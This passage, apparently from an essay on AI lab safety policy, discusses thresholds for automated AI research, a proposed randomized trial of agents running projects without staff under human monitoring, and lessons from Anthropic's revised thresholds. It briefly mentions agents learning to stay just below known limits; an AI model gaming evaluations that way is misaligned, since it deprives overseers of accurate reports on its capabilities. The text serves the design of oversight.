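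Agents that know the limits may learn to stay just below them, so the paper recommends keeping the limits secret from the agents. The lab could still fix the limits in advance and give them to an outside auditor before the first stage, which would make it hard to loosen them quietly later.

### Letting agents run part of a lab

A lab could directly test whether it still needs its researchers by stopping people from helping with some of its projects and measuring how much progress slows. None of the approaches above does this. This test would go further than the human–AI comparisons that Chan and colleagues propose, which cover one task at a time.

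A lab could choose 40 projects and randomly assign half to agents alone and half to its usual teams of people and agents, giving both groups the same amount of compute. Staff could watch the agents and stop them if something dangerous happened, but not advise them. The projects would have to be new and the trial last several months, so that the agents couldn't rely on people's plans. Experts would then grade the results without knowing which group had produced them.

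The trial would slow progress only slightly. In the hypothetical lab, 40,000 agents working without staff were 47% slower than the staff and agents together. If the trial covered 5% of the lab's work for three months, the lab would lose about 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.47 = 0.6% of a year's progress.

The trial would be imprecise, however, because a few projects usually account for much of a lab's progress. Suppose the standard deviation of a project's value is as large as its average value. With 20 projects in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 32% of the average. The trial could not reliably detect a slowdown of 25%, the limit in Cotra's test of full automation. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 250 projects in each group. But 20 projects would be enough to show whether the agents got completely stuck, so the trial could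 help to establish adequacy, meaning any progress at all without people.

Success on part of the work wouldn't prove that agents could run the whole lab. They could still use tools and ideas from the people working on everything else, and they wouldn't have had to divide the lab's chips among competing projects. A failure would be more informative, if the agents had the same resources as the mixed teams.

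### Earlier and easier thresholds

Because thorough assessments take so long, a lab might want an earlier warning that is easier to check. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add such thresholds below its main one for automated research, with less demanding precautions. Toner and colleagues give a reason to do so. They arrange research work on a ladder, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting a lab's strategy at the top. A lab may not see much evidence about the top until shortly before AI can do everything, and signs such as changes in hiring could come even later.

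One simple threshold would be the amount of work that agents do without human review. A lab can measure this from its own records, without working out how much AI has sped up its progress. Anthropic's rule about "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is a threshold of this kind, but it doesn't specify how large. A limit on the number of agents would be easy to get around, because a lab could run fewer, faster agents on the same chips. Counting the agents' tokens as well as their hours would make the limit harder to evade.

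Anthropic's experience also shows the drawbacks of thresholds and frequent testing. Its first policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that reaching its original threshold for these abilities didn't justify the safeguards, and used the threshold to trigger further testing instead. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. If a threshold keeps causing false alarms, staff may stop taking it seriously. Outsiders also have less reason to trust a company's thresholds each time it relaxes one.

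How much a false alarm disrupts a lab depends on what the threshold triggers. Halting development could delay the lab by months, but keeping fuller logs or bringing in an outside reviewer would delay it much less. A cautious threshold that triggers only these smaller steps is easier to keep, even if it turns out to have been set too low.
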